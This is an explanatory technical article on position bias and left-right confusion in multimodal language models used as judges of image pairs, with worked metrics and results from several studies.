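# Position bias and left-right confusion when multimodal language models compare two images

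## What happens when a model is asked which of two images is better?

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Developers use such models as judges, asking them which of two pictures is better instead of paying people to compare them. The pictures usually come from an image generator, a program that draws what a written prompt describes, and "better" usually means truer to the prompt and freer of visual faults. Each picture is a candidate, and its place in the request (first or second, A or B, left or right) is its slot.

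Two kinds of error make these verdicts less reliable than they look. Some judges tend to choose the picture in one position, regardless of which picture is there, and some attribute what is visible in one picture to the other. In an invented example, someone asks an image generator for a car parked by the sea and gets one picture of a red car with a warped front wheel and one of a blue car with nothing wrong. The pictures are otherwise equally good, so the judge should choose the blue car.

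### From two pictures to one answer

A typical request is short. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) sent their judges the generator's prompt, followed by the label "Image 1" and the first picture, then the label "Image 2" and the second picture. The request ended by asking which image better matches the prompt and has higher overall quality, and the judge had to answer with a number only.

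A language model processes tokens, which are long lists of numbers (vectors) that each represent a word, a piece of a word or a small area of an image. Text converts to tokens directly. For images, a separate vision encoder cuts the picture into square patches and computes a vector for each. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from the Qwen family, whose parameters anyone can download. Its patches lie 14 pixels apart, and the model groups each set of four neighbours. In its successor, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network compresses each two-by-two block of patch vectors into a single token.

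The number of tokens per image depends on the model and the image's size. The older LLaVA models use 576. In the experiments in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), an image of 384 by 384 pixels became 144 tokens, so each token represented a square of 32 by 32 pixels. At that scale, a wheel 64 pixels across has the area of four tokens, so four of the two images' 288 tokens contain the evidence that should decide between the two cars.

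The tokens enter the language model as one sequence: label, red car, label, blue car, question. Each token has a position code that marks where it lies. Qwen models build this code from three numbers, for time, height and width. As *Qwen-3D* (2026) explains, the three numbers are equal for text and increase together from one token to the next, while for an image the height and width numbers record each token's row and column. Each new stretch of text or image starts its numbering after the highest number in the previous stretch, so the two cars never share a position.

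In each of a model's dozens of layers, information moves between tokens through attention, an operation in which each token's vector takes in a weighted mixture of other tokens' vectors. Most language models use causal attention, which lets a token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. This suits text, which the model writes one token at a time. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the asymmetry it creates between two images. The second image's tokens can draw on the first image, but not the reverse. If the red car comes first, the model encodes it without information about the blue car, then encodes the blue car with information about the red one. Only the tokens of the question at the end can draw on both images in full.

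Newer designs change the attention mechanism but still process the sequence in one direction. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes the Qwen3.5 models, in which three out of four layers use linear attention, a less compute-intensive variant that keeps a running summary of earlier tokens instead of attending to each one.

After the last token of the question, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose "1" gets 0.82 and "2" gets 0.18. The log-odds of the first label over the second is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, ln(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5. Zero means an even split, a positive value means the model favours the first slot, and a negative value means it favours the second. Some of the probability can also fall on other tokens, such as the start of a refusal to choose. Chang and colleagues treat an answer as unreadable when the two labels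 together receive less than half of the probability.

Some commercial models return only text, without these numbers, so a researcher learns which image won but not by how much. Many requests also ask for an analysis before the verdict, so the verdict token can depend on every word of the analysis, including any false statement about a wheel.

### Separate images or one joined picture

The request above keeps the candidates as separate images. The other common format joins them into a single picture. In one of its set-ups, *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026), a test of how well models spot small differences, places the two images side by side with a black line one pixel wide between them, so the slots are left and right.

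Besides the wording, this changes how the images are encoded and the order of their tokens. The encoder normally processes separate images one at a time, so information from the two cars cannot be combined until both are inside the language model. In a joined picture, the encoder processes both cars in the same pass. Models that lay out image tokens row by row then receive the top strip of the left car, the top strip of the right car, the next strip of the left, and so on. Neither car comes entirely before the other, but the left one comes first in every row.

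Joining two images side by side can also lower their resolution. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) fitted each separate image into a box of 448 pixels for a Qwen judge. Two square candidates joined side by side and fitted into the same box would each have a quarter of the pixels they have separately.

For some tasks, a model may handle separate images and panels within a single image in much the same way. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* gave a model six separate images, each showing one letter, and asked it to list the letters in order. The model did so correctly in 97% of trials, and the internal signal that tracks which item comes next behaved as it did for six panels in a single strip. However, the images were all the same size, so the experiment does not show whether that signal counts images or positions in the token sequence. Listing letters is also a much easier task than comparing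 two cars.

### Scoring one image and comparing two

A developer can avoid showing two images together by asking the judge to score each one separately. The judge sees the prompt with one image at a time, and the image with the higher score is preferred. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), a test of judges for image generators, used this method for models that accept only one image, and counted a preference only when the scores differed by more than a threshold.

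Scoring each image in a separate request avoids position bias and left-right confusion, because the model sees only one image at a time. However, Chang and colleagues found that ratings from one to ten separate close candidates poorly. Both cars might well get an 8, even though one has a warped wheel. A comparison lets the judge see the difference directly, but unlike a score, its result also depends on how the images are arranged.

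Image order can still affect the answer when a model is asked to score a pair of images instead of choosing between them. In *PAIRBENCH*, Feizi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2025) asked models how similar two images are, a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on order. They show cases where GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave different scores when the same two images were swapped.

### The two errors

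The first error is slot preference, which most of the literature calls position bias. When comparing a red car with a blue car, a judge with this fault picks whichever comes first.

Such a judge need not be blind to the wheel. Imagine that what it extracts from the pictures is worth 0.5 in log-odds in favour of the blue car, and that standing first is worth 1.0 to either candidate. With the blue car first, the two add up to 1.5 and the blue car gets a probability of 0.82. With the red car first, the slot's 1.0 outweighs the 0.5 against it, and the red car wins with 0.62. The wheel moved the probabilities in both cases, but the slot decided the winner. (Real slot preferences may not behave like a fixed bonus; the sum only shows how a judge can respond to content and still follow position.)

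Evidence of this bias in text-only judges goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which defined the bias and measured it in several models. *MLLM-Bench* (2023) included an early check of GPT-4V, and broader evidence on multimodal judges followed in 2024. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covered text answers about an image, and *MJ-Bench* (2024) covered pairs of candidate images.

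The second error is the left-right swap, which takes two forms. In one, the judge detects the warped wheel but attributes it to the blue car. It may then reason correctly from that mistake, counting the wheel as a defect and concluding that the red car is better. In the other, the judge describes both cars correctly and concludes that the blue one is better, but then names the side the red one is on.

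The two errors can produce the same wrong verdict, but swapping the images and asking again reveals slot preference and can miss left-right confusion. A judge that wrongly attributes the flawed wheel to the blue car in both orders will choose the red car both times, so it will appear reliable.

### What depends on the verdict

Developers use judges to rank systems. *VisionQ* (2026), for example, examines whether judges can replace human readers in comparing the outputs of computer vision methods. Slot preference does the most harm in these rankings when the order of the images is not random. Seo's dataset is sorted by identifier, which usually puts the same generator's image first. A judge that favours slot A would then appear to favour that generator, so Seo also rotated the candidates.

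A judge can also choose the image that a user receives. One of Seo's prompts was for a Chilean family lunch with children finishing a homemade *pastel de choclo*. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, compared three candidates and chose whichever was in slot A. Human raters had scored the images 0.00, 0.50 and 0.83 out of 1 for how well they matched the prompt, so the order alone determined whether the user got the worst image or the best.

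The third use is training image generators. In a common method, the generator produces several images for one prompt, a judge model compares them, and the generator is trained to favour the kinds of images that win more often. Any bias in the judge therefore affects the reward. One published implementation shows the judge each pair only once, always with the earlier-generated image first. When Chang and colleagues followed that procedure with a judge that favours the first slot, the reward tracked the order in which the images were generated.

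In *Judging to Improve*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) used a judge's preferences to train a generator of 3D furniture models. This carries a related risk, because the generator can learn the judge's quirks instead of quality, and the same judge will then rate the result highly. They therefore reserved a second judge, from a different model family, for the final evaluation.

### Judging images and judging text answers

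Much of the research on multimodal judges concerns a different task, in which the judge receives one image, a question about it and two written answers, and must say which answer is better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines its comparisons this way. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) have the judge score a single answer to a question about one image.

In this task, the model compares two passages of text using the same image as evidence for both. It can still prefer a passage because of the slot it occupies, but it cannot attribute one candidate image's contents to the other because there is only one image.

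Neglecting the image also has a different effect when a judge compares two images rather than two answers. Lee and colleagues replaced the image with a black rectangle, which should make a sound judge cut its score sharply. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its scores by 91% of the possible drop on average, but GPT-5.1 lowered its scores by only 19%. A judge that barely uses the image can still choose between two answers, since one may be longer or more detailed. In a comparison of two cars, only the candidates' positions distinguish them once the visual evidence is gone. Asaria and colleagues saw something close to this when they showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B seven images in one request. The model's answers followed position alone, so the researchers went back to showing it two.

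Results on remedies therefore do not automatically carry over to comparisons of two images. Chen and colleagues, in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, tried extra reasoning steps before the verdict, and *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* directs the judge to check answers against the image. Both worked with text answers. Checking a text answer against the only image in the request does not test whether a model can keep the details of two images separate, such as not attributing a red car's wheel to a blue car in the other image.

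## How can a test tell slot preference from chance and from honest disagreement?

Suppose a judge model is shown the red car first and picks it, although human annotators preferred the blue one. The model may favour the first slot. It may also have answered more or less at random because the two pictures seemed equally good, or given less weight to a warped wheel than the annotators did. One verdict isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, so researchers use order reversal, in which they swap the two images, ask again and compare the answers.

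### Counting the outcomes

If the judge has to pick a winner, a pair shown in both orders can end with the same image winning twice, with the first slot winning twice, or with the second slot winning twice. The winning image changes only when the same slot wins twice. Say that among N pairs, F go to the first slot both times and S go to the second slot both times. Then

flip rate = (F + S) / N.

The flip rate has no direction. For that one needs the slot-choice rate, the share of all 2N verdicts that name the first slot. A pair with a stable winner adds one verdict to each slot, so

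slot-choice rate = 1/2 + (F − S) / 2N.

A judge that flips often, but equally in both directions, has a slot-choice rate of 50%. Similar flip rates can also accompany different slot preferences. A text judge in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) flipped on 8.8% of pairs in one political science study and 8.5% in another, but it leaned towards the second slot in the first study and hardly leaned in the other. *BayesJudge* (2026) gives the counts F and S for judges of written summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot twice on 794 pairs and the first slot twice on one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the counts were 68 and 38.

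When annotators have marked the better image, another measure is accuracy with the better image first minus accuracy with the better image second. Pairs that the judge gets right in both orders raise both accuracies equally, so the gap is (F − S) / N. This is the measure that separates slot preference from honest disagreement, because a judge whose taste differs from the annotators' loses accuracy equally in both orders, which leaves the gap unchanged.

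To measure slot preference, a test has to compare accuracy when the better image is first with accuracy when it is second. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) instead subtracts accuracy in the reversed order from accuracy in the benchmark's original order. That works if the benchmark nearly always lists the better image in the same slot. If the better image comes first in half of the pairs, the difference is close to zero even for a judge that always picks the first slot.

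Allowing ties can lower a judge's flip rate while making its verdicts less consistent overall, because the flip rate counts only pairs on which the winner reverses when the order is swapped. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, distinguish these reversals from pairs on which the judge names a winner in one order and answers "Equal" in the other. When they gave GPT-5-mini the option of a tie, with the source article placed before the summaries, reversals fell from 27.1% of pairs to 12.8%, but the judge moved between a winner and a tie on another 26.4%.

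### Separating the judgement from the slot

Why do some pairs flip and others not? A simple model gives an answer. Let L(x, y) be the judge's log-odds for the first-shown image when x comes first and y second. The model splits this number in two:

L(x, y) = m(x, y) + b.

Here m(x, y) is how strongly the judge prefers x to y on what it sees in them, so m(y, x) = −m(x, y). The constant b is the slot preference, positive for a judge that favours the first slot. Exchanging the images reverses the sign of m and leaves b alone:

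L(y, x) = −m(x, y) + b.

Half the difference between the two readings is therefore m, and half their sum is b. In the invented car comparison, the log-odds for the first slot were 1.5 with the blue car first and 0.5 with the red car first, so m = (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5 in favour of the blue car, and b = (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.0. Chang and colleagues use the whole difference, 2m, as their two-order margin, in which any constant slot preference cancels out.

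The first slot wins both times if m + b and −m + b are both positive, which means b > |m|. The second slot wins both times if both sums are negative, which means b < −|m|. Leaving exact ties aside, a verdict flips only when |m| < |b|.

The flip rate therefore depends heavily on which pairs are tested. A judge with b = 1.0 never flips on pairs that it separates by more than 1.0, no matter how many are tested. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own check, which reversed the order only for answers from two models of clearly different strength. Similarly, one benchmark may have a higher flip rate than another simply because its pairs are closer.

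Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, trace the model to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977 and fit it to text judges. Their version also assumes that m is the difference between two scores, one per candidate. With this assumption, a test can sometimes recover b without asking about any pair twice. If it shows A before B, B before C and C before A, the three log-odds add up to 3b, because every score is added once and subtracted once. But the assumption rules out a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and Chang and colleagues found such cycles among the verdicts of Qwen3-VL-8B. It also doesn't help a study that compares two generators and always shows the same one first, because a slot preference and a real difference in quality would produce identical data.

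A single pair cannot show whether b is constant, because its two readings always yield some m and some b. Across pairs and formats, the evidence that b is constant is mixed at best. Zarei and colleagues found that when the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot twice on 52.25% of pairs and the second slot twice on 1.00%. When the article came after the summaries, the figures were 7.17% and 25.50%. The value of b therefore depends on the request format as well as the judge.

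Cai and colleagues point out that averaging the two orders' probabilities is not quite the same as removing b. The blue car gets 0.82 when it comes first and 0.38 when it comes second. The average, 0.60, corresponds to log-odds of about 0.40, which is less than m, 0.50. The average still picks the right winner, but it understates how much the wheel affects the judge's choice. *OSCAR* (2026) shows that, in general, a statistical model that leaves out position underestimates how sensitive a judge is to quality.

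### Allowing for chance

Many judges sometimes name a different winner when given exactly the same request again, a possibility the discussion so far has ignored. The share of verdicts that change in this way is the re-query floor, and a flip rate means little without it.

The floor differs widely between judges. In *JEV versus LLMs*, 493 repeated requests produced the same winner 98.6% of the time, a floor of 1.4%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an average of 14% for its text judges. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick its most probable next token, does not guarantee identical verdicts. Zarei and colleagues did this wherever the model allowed it, but between identical passes GPT-4o-mini still changed about 2% of its verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120b, which samples a chain of reasoning before it answers, changed 12 to 15%.

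*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) shows that a flip rate can be misleading on its own. It tested three closed models on multiple-choice exam questions with the options reordered. For two of the models, reordering the options changed the answer about as often as repeating the question unchanged.

Sometimes the flip rate alone is enough to rule out chance. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, consider a judge with no slot preference that picks its favoured answer with probability p each time. Its verdicts on the two orders disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. A judge that ignores content and picks the first slot with probability q flips with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least one half. Among their text judges, Gemma 2 flipped on 78.8% of pairs, which would correspond to picking the first slot about 88% of the time if it ignored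 content. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 flipped on 47.3% and 42.1%, so their flip rates alone can't rule out chance.

Below one half, the re-query floor does the work. Let p₁ be the probability that image x wins when it comes first, and p₂ the probability that it wins when it comes second. If separate answers are independent,

- reversing the order changes the winner with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁);
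- repeating the request changes it, averaged over the two orders, with probability p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂).

For each pair, the flip rate minus the re-query floor is (p₁ − p₂)², the square of the effect of order on an image's chance of winning. Over a set of pairs, the difference is the average of these squares, which is zero for a judge that ignores order, no matter how noisy that judge is. If the judge of the two cars draws its answers at random from its probabilities, it flips 57.8% of the time when the order is swapped and gives a different answer to a repeated request 38.4% of the time. The difference of 19.4 points is the square of 0.44, the amount by which being shown first raises either car's chance of winning.

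If order shifts an image's chance of winning by ten percentage points, the flip rate rises only one point above the floor, because the shift is squared. A study of a few hundred pairs would probably miss that increase. The slot-choice rate moves by five points, so it is the better measure of weak preferences, provided that they all favor the same slot.

### A worked example with 729 pairs

MJ-Bench contains 729 pairs that test whether an image matches its caption, and for each pair annotators have marked the image they prefer. Chang and colleagues put these pairs to five open-weight judges in both orders. They took whichever label had the higher probability instead of sampling an answer, so chance has almost no role here. (In a related check on larger sets of images, repeating the request to Qwen3-VL-8B never changed its top pick in 128 trials.)

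Qwen3-VL-8B picked the preferred image in 86.6% of the pairs when that image came first and in 45.1% when it came second. The 41.5-point gap equals (F − S)/N, so the first slot must have won both times on at least 41.5% of the pairs. The judge was right in both orders on at most 45.1% of the pairs and at least 31.7%, because 86.6% and 45.1% add up to 31.7 points more than 100%. The same arithmetic gives limits for the other judges.

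| Judge | Right, preferred image first | Right, preferred image second | Gap (points) | Right in both orders | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.6% | 45.1% | 41.5 | 31.7–45.1% | 41.5–68.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78.6% | 57.2% | 21.4 | 35.8–57.2% | 21.4–64.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.4% | 43.3% | 43.1 | 29.7–43.3% | 43.1–70.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 83.2% | 49.7% | 33.5 | 32.9–49.7% | 33.5–67.1% |
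| UnifiedReward-7B | 68.4% | 61.0% | 7.4 | 29.4–61.0% | 7.4–70.6% |

The ranges are wide because two accuracies don't determine how many pairs fall into each outcome. UnifiedReward's small gap could come from few flips, or from many flips in opposite directions that cancel out.

In the additive model, if b is positive and constant, the second slot never wins in both orders. The flip rate then equals the accuracy gap between the two orders, and the judge is right in both orders exactly as often as it is right with the preferred image second. For Qwen3-VL-8B, that means 41.5% flips, 45.1% right twice and 13.4% wrong twice. Other data from Chang and colleagues support this reading. On pairs drawn from the three images that people ranked highest for a prompt, the same judge changed its choice on 45% of pairs when the order was swapped. The first-shown image won both times on 45% of all pairs,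 so practically all of the flips favored the first slot.

Honest disagreement would be among the 13.4% of pairs on which the judge preferred, in both orders, the image that the annotators had rejected.

### Closed models and edited images

When a closed model returns no probabilities, a tester has to count its verdicts. The broadest test of this kind for pairs of images is EditJudgeBias, which Huang, Song and Chen (2026) introduced in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* to test models that judge edited pictures. Its 1,196 samples come from five public benchmarks, and each consists of an original picture, an instruction for changing it and the edited result.

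The researchers varied 13 things that should not affect a verdict, such as a small sticker in the picture, a made-up majority opinion, and the order of the images. Three models and several human annotators checked whether the changes to the pictures left the requested edit intact. One of those models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was also one of the judges being tested. The researchers treated one doubtful case, a magnified inset, separately. Swapping two images doesn't require this check because it changes no pixels.

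The order-reversal test used 616 pairs, each with two edits of the same picture under the same instruction. People had a clear preference on 438 of them. The five judges could answer A, B or Tie. Four were general models, and the fifth was VIEScore, a scoring rubric that the researchers ran on GPT-4o.

| Judge | Verdict changed when the order changed (ties included) | Same image won in both orders | Agreed with people in the original order, when it named a winner |
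|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.1% | 76.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.4% | 80.8% | 84.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 79.4% | 87.8% |
| VIEScore on GPT-4o | 31.2% | 63.5% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 64.8% | 31.1% | 49.9% |

The first column also counts verdicts that changed to or from a tie, so its figures are upper limits on the flip rate. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, such changes may well make up most of the total. They hardly matter for Qwen3.5-Plus, because its flip rate was 60.9%, above the 50% limit for pure chance and far above its re-query floor of 10.5%. That floor was the highest of the five, and the lowest was 1.0%.

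Huang and colleagues found that reversing the order flipped verdicts more often than repeating the same request did, for all five judges. They then tested a sixth judge, Qwen3-VL-32B. Reversing the order flipped 45.5% of its verdicts, and repeating the request flipped 1.2%.

The problem extends beyond small open models, but its size varies greatly. Qwen3.5-Plus agreed with people no more often than chance. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept most of their verdicts, although changing 10 or 15% of them is still a lot when two image generators are nearly tied.

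A floor measured on one task is also a poor guide to the floor on another. Of the five judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the most consistent comparisons but the least consistent scores. When the researchers asked it to rate a single edit from 1 to 10 and then repeated the request, its ratings changed by roughly one and a half points.

### Errors that order reversal cannot reveal

Slot preference does not easily explain another result for Qwen3.5-Plus. On the pairs where it chose the same image in both orders, it agreed with people only 36.7% of the time, while the other four judges agreed with people 82.7% to 92.8% of the time on their own stable pairs. Guessing would give about 50%, so something made Qwen3.5-Plus favor the image people did not choose. The cause could be unusual preferences, something peculiar to the few pairs with stable verdicts, or left-right swaps. The experiment was not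 designed to distinguish these explanations, and reversing the order again would not help.

A judge's verdicts alone don't show whether it is right; one also has to know which image is better. Suppose a second judge always names the opposite side from the first. Wherever the first picks image x in both orders, the second picks image y in both orders. Wherever the first picks the same slot twice, the second picks the other slot twice. The two judges therefore have the same flip rates and re-query floors, and if the first has no slot preference, their slot-choice rates are both 50%. Yet if the first judge is always right, the second is always wrong. Zarei and colleagues make the same reservation about their own flip rates, which measure a judge's agreement with itself.

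A judge that swaps details between the two images in only one order can appear to prefer a slot. Suppose the red car has a warped wheel and the blue car doesn't. When the red car comes first, the judge attributes the warped wheel to the blue car and picks the red one. When the blue car comes first, it describes both correctly and picks the blue one. It picks the first slot both times, so the counts can't distinguish this error from slot preference, although it needs a different remedy.

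Swaps may also occur at random. Suppose a judge correctly perceives which image is better with probability p, and then, independently, names the wrong side with probability q. It gives the right answer if it perceives correctly and names correctly, or if it makes both mistakes and they cancel:

accuracy = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, accuracy is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If the judge perceives a pair the same way on every request, reversing the order and repeating the request each change 2q(1 − q), or 18%, of its verdicts. A comparison with the re-query floor would therefore attribute these swaps to chance.

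Pairs with a known answer show how much accuracy is lost but not why, since a judge with p = 0.82 and no swaps would score the same as one with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. To separate swaps from other errors, a tester can first ask about each image alone, where no swap can occur. If that yields p = 0.9 and comparisons yield 0.82, then q = (0.9 − 0.82)/(2 × 0.9 − 1) = 0.1, assuming that the judge assesses each image as accurately in a pair as it does alone.

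The known answer should also come from how the images were made, for example by copying an undistorted picture and warping the wheel in the copy. Human preferences are a poor substitute because people often disagree. When Awuni and colleagues had two trained annotators compare 400 pairs of written answers, they agreed on 66.5% of them. If preferences like these serve as the answer key, a judge that names the wrong side is hard to distinguish from a person with a different opinion.

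## How strong is the preference for one slot, and which models show it?

Seo's October 2026 experiment, the source of the Chilean lunch example, measured slot preference in judges that choose one image from several. Its 300 prompts describe scenes from ten countries, such as family meals, greetings and religious customs. For each prompt, the judge saw three or four images from different generators and chose the one to return to the user. Seo showed every set in three orders, rotating the images through the slots. The judge always answered with its most probable token, so random sampling did not affect its choices.

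Qwen3-VL-4B chose the first slot in 48.8% of 900 calls. A judge picking at random would have chosen it 27.8% of the time, because 100 of the sets had three images and 200 had four. In the four-image sets, the model chose the first slot 46.0% of the time, the second 24.7%, the third 18.8% and the fourth 10.5%.

The judge did not choose the same image in all three orders on 59.7% of prompts. This figure is higher than a flip rate for pairs would be, because three orders give more chances to disagree than two. The judge chose one image in all three orders on 121 prompts, split two to one on another 121, and chose three different images on 58. On average, two orders therefore produced different winners about 46% of the time. The figure would be 72% for a judge that picked images at random.

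Qwen3-VL-4B's choices also depended on the images themselves. When images from GPT-Image, the generator people rated highest, came first, the best slot, the model chose them 86.7% of the time. It chose them 27.4% of the time in 62 appearances in the fourth slot, the worst one. Images from Flux.1-Dev, the lowest-rated generator, won 22.0% of the time from the first slot, slightly less often than GPT-Image's did from the fourth. They never won in 138 appearances in the fourth slot.

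### Is it the slot or the letter A?

In most tests the first image also has the first label, so a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first slot. Seo's prompt also asked for a full ranking with the winner at the top, which might have led the judge to start its list with A. After seeing the main results, Seo ran the 4B judge again without the ranking, and then with two-character codes in place of the letters. Another run added the missing fourth order for the four-image sets.

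| Judge and request | Picks first slot | Chance | Choice changes with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, main run | 48.8% | 27.8% | 59.7% |
| Same, no ranking | 44.8% | 27.8% | 54.0% |
| Same, codes instead of letters | 51.8% | 27.8% | 62.7% |
| Same, four-image sets in all four orders | 52.5% | 25.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, 8-bit weights | 48.2% | 27.8% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, 8-bit weights | 27.3% | 27.8% | 43.0% |
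| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 43.0% | 27.8% | 97.6% |

The preference persisted through all three changes, so neither the letter nor the ranking explains it. The run with all four orders is the cleanest of these measurements because each image appears once in every slot. A judge that always picks the same image then picks each slot equally often, so differences in image quality cannot affect how often it picks each slot. The three-image sets in the main run also meet this condition, and the judge picked the first slot in 54.3% of them, against 33.3% by chance.

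SmolVLM2-2.2B, a still smaller model, favored different slots depending on the number of images, so its average in the table makes its bias look milder than Qwen3-VL-4B's. With three images it picked the second slot 71.8% of the time and the first 19.0%. With four images it picked the first slot 54.9% of the time and the second 39.7%. Its choice changed on 97.6% of prompts when the images were reordered, compared with 92% for random picking, because a judge that sticks to one slot picks a new image in every order. SmolVLM2 saw smaller images than Qwen and answered in a simpler format, so the difference between them isn't purely one of ability. Still, people rated its choices lower than a random pick from the same sets.

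### A larger judge without an average preference

Qwen3-VL-8B, the next size up, picked the first slot in 27.3% of calls, almost exactly the chance rate. Seo had to store its weights at reduced precision (8 bits each) to fit it in memory, so he reran the 4B judge the same way. The 4B judge still showed its preference, so the lower precision doesn't explain the difference. The 8B judge also chose better images. The 8B result comes from a single run, also added after the main results.

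The 27.3% may hide a small preference for the first slot. With only three orders, one image in each four-image set never came first. Seo's counts show that 62 of these images came from GPT-Image and 138 from Imagen3, the two generators that people rated highest. A judge that ignored position and favoured good images would therefore pick the first slot less often than chance. If it preferred the excluded image in 35% of those sets, for example, its first-slot share would be 25.6% instead of 27.8%. The missing order also lowered the 4B judge's first-slot share in these sets, which rose from 46.0% to 52.5% when the fourth order was added.

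Any remaining slot preference in the 8B judge must still be far weaker than in the 4B judge, but the 8B judge changed its choice on 43.0% of prompts. Both can be true because changes towards different slots cancel in the average, just as opposite flips do with pairs.

In the additive model, this would mean that the slot preference b is positive for some sets of images and negative for others, with an average near zero. Alternatively, an image's appeal might depend on what comes before it. A plain picture of a car might do well after a cluttered one and badly after a striking one, whichever slot it occupies. Seo's data do not distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a judge whose choices depend on order would pass a test that reports only how often it picks each slot.

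Similarity scores are an even clearer case, because there is no winner and so no slot to favour. In *PAIRBENCH*, Feizi and colleagues paired photographs with slightly shrunken copies, altered copies (blurred, rotated or recoloured, for instance) and unrelated pictures. They asked models to rate each pair's similarity from 1 to 10, in both orders. Their measure of symmetry is the share of pairs whose two scores differ by at most one point. Most models fell short even with that allowance. The models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and open models such as Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5, are old by late-2026 standards. The measure also somewhat overstates the effect of order. It compares one score per order, so ordinary variation between repeated requests can count as asymmetry, and it treats a pair as asymmetric when either score is invalid.

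### The same model with a different request

Larger models can still prefer one slot, although Seo's comparison might suggest that the preference disappears as models grow. In the MJ-Bench results of Chang and colleagues, the accuracy gap for Qwen3-VL-8B, which Seo also tested, implies that the model picked the first slot in about 71% of its verdicts. Qwen3-VL-32B, four times the size, still picked it in about 61%.

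The studies differ in too many ways to say what caused the discrepancy. Chang and colleagues showed two images and asked for only a number, while Seo showed three or four and asked for a ranking. Their prompts and pictures also differed. Seo found that removing the ranking made little difference to the 4B judge, but didn't try that on the 8B judge. The two results do show that a model's slot preference can change with the request and the set of images. A developer who reads that Qwen3-VL-8B has no position bias, and then uses it to compare pairs, could be badly wrong.

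### Do choices change mainly on close calls?

If the additive model is right, choices should change mainly on prompts where the images are nearly equal. Seo, again using Qwen3-VL-4B as the judge, compared prompts by the gap between the best and worst human rating in each set.

| Gap between best and worst image (scale 0 to 1) | Prompts | Choice changes with order | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
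| 0.00–0.33 | 148 | 62.8% | 54.7–70.3% |
| 0.38–0.50 | 83 | 59.0% | 48.2–69.9% |
| 0.58–1.00 | 69 | 53.6% | 42.0–65.2% |

The trend is in the predicted direction but weak. The top and bottom rows differ by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 14, so the data are consistent with no trend. Even where people saw a large gap in quality, the judge's verdict changed on more than half of the prompts.

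This is a poor test of the model, however, because two excellent images and one terrible one produce a wide gap between best and worst without making the choice easy. A better indicator of difficulty is how many images are close to the best. The choice changed on 55.9% of prompts when one image was clearly the best, and on 65.5% when two were close at the top. The intervals for these two rates overlap too.

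A more basic problem is that m in the additive model is the judge's own preference, but Seo sorted the prompts by human ratings. If a flaw that people find glaring barely affects the 4B judge's preference, m is close to zero for that set. Each rating is an average over a few annotators, and noise in these ratings would flatten the trend further. The results therefore do not refute the additive model, but they do show that a developer can't avoid position bias by comparing only images that people would find easy to tell apart.

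### Older models and other kinds of comparison

Gemini 2.0 Flash had a much smaller preference than Qwen3-VL-4B. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *EditReward*, tested it on GenAI-Bench, where the judge compares two edits of a picture. They arranged the pairs so that the better edit was always on the left, and then so that it was always on the right. The model was right 55.28% of the time in the first arrangement and 50.16% in the second. (Random answers score only about 26% on this benchmark, so the second figure is well above guessing.)

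Wu and colleagues give no margin of error for the five-point gap. The benchmark has roughly 900 editing pairs, and if reversing the order changed whether the model was right on 30% of them, the margin would be about 3.6 points. A preference for the left is therefore likely, though its size is uncertain. As with UnifiedReward, the model may still change its answer on many pairs when the order is reversed, even though the gap is small. Wu and colleagues used closed models between April and June 2025, and Google has since replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash several times.

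Position bias also appears when each candidate is a series of pictures. In *Order Matters* (August 2026), Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues asked judge models to compare two versions of an illustrated procedure, such as the steps for frying an egg. One version was correct, and the other had steps swapped or pictures replaced with ones from a different recipe. The main judges were two models with 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-OneVision and LLaVA-Critic, and the paper reports a bias of up to 15% towards the series that came first.

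The same study describes "primacy" and "recency" effects, which are easy to mistake for slot preference but concern where the faulty picture falls within its series. After training on the task, for example, the best judge was right 70% of the time when the foreign picture came first in the series, but only 51 to 55% of the time when it was in the middle. This gap reflects how well the judge notices faults, and it would exist even if the judge treated both slots alike.

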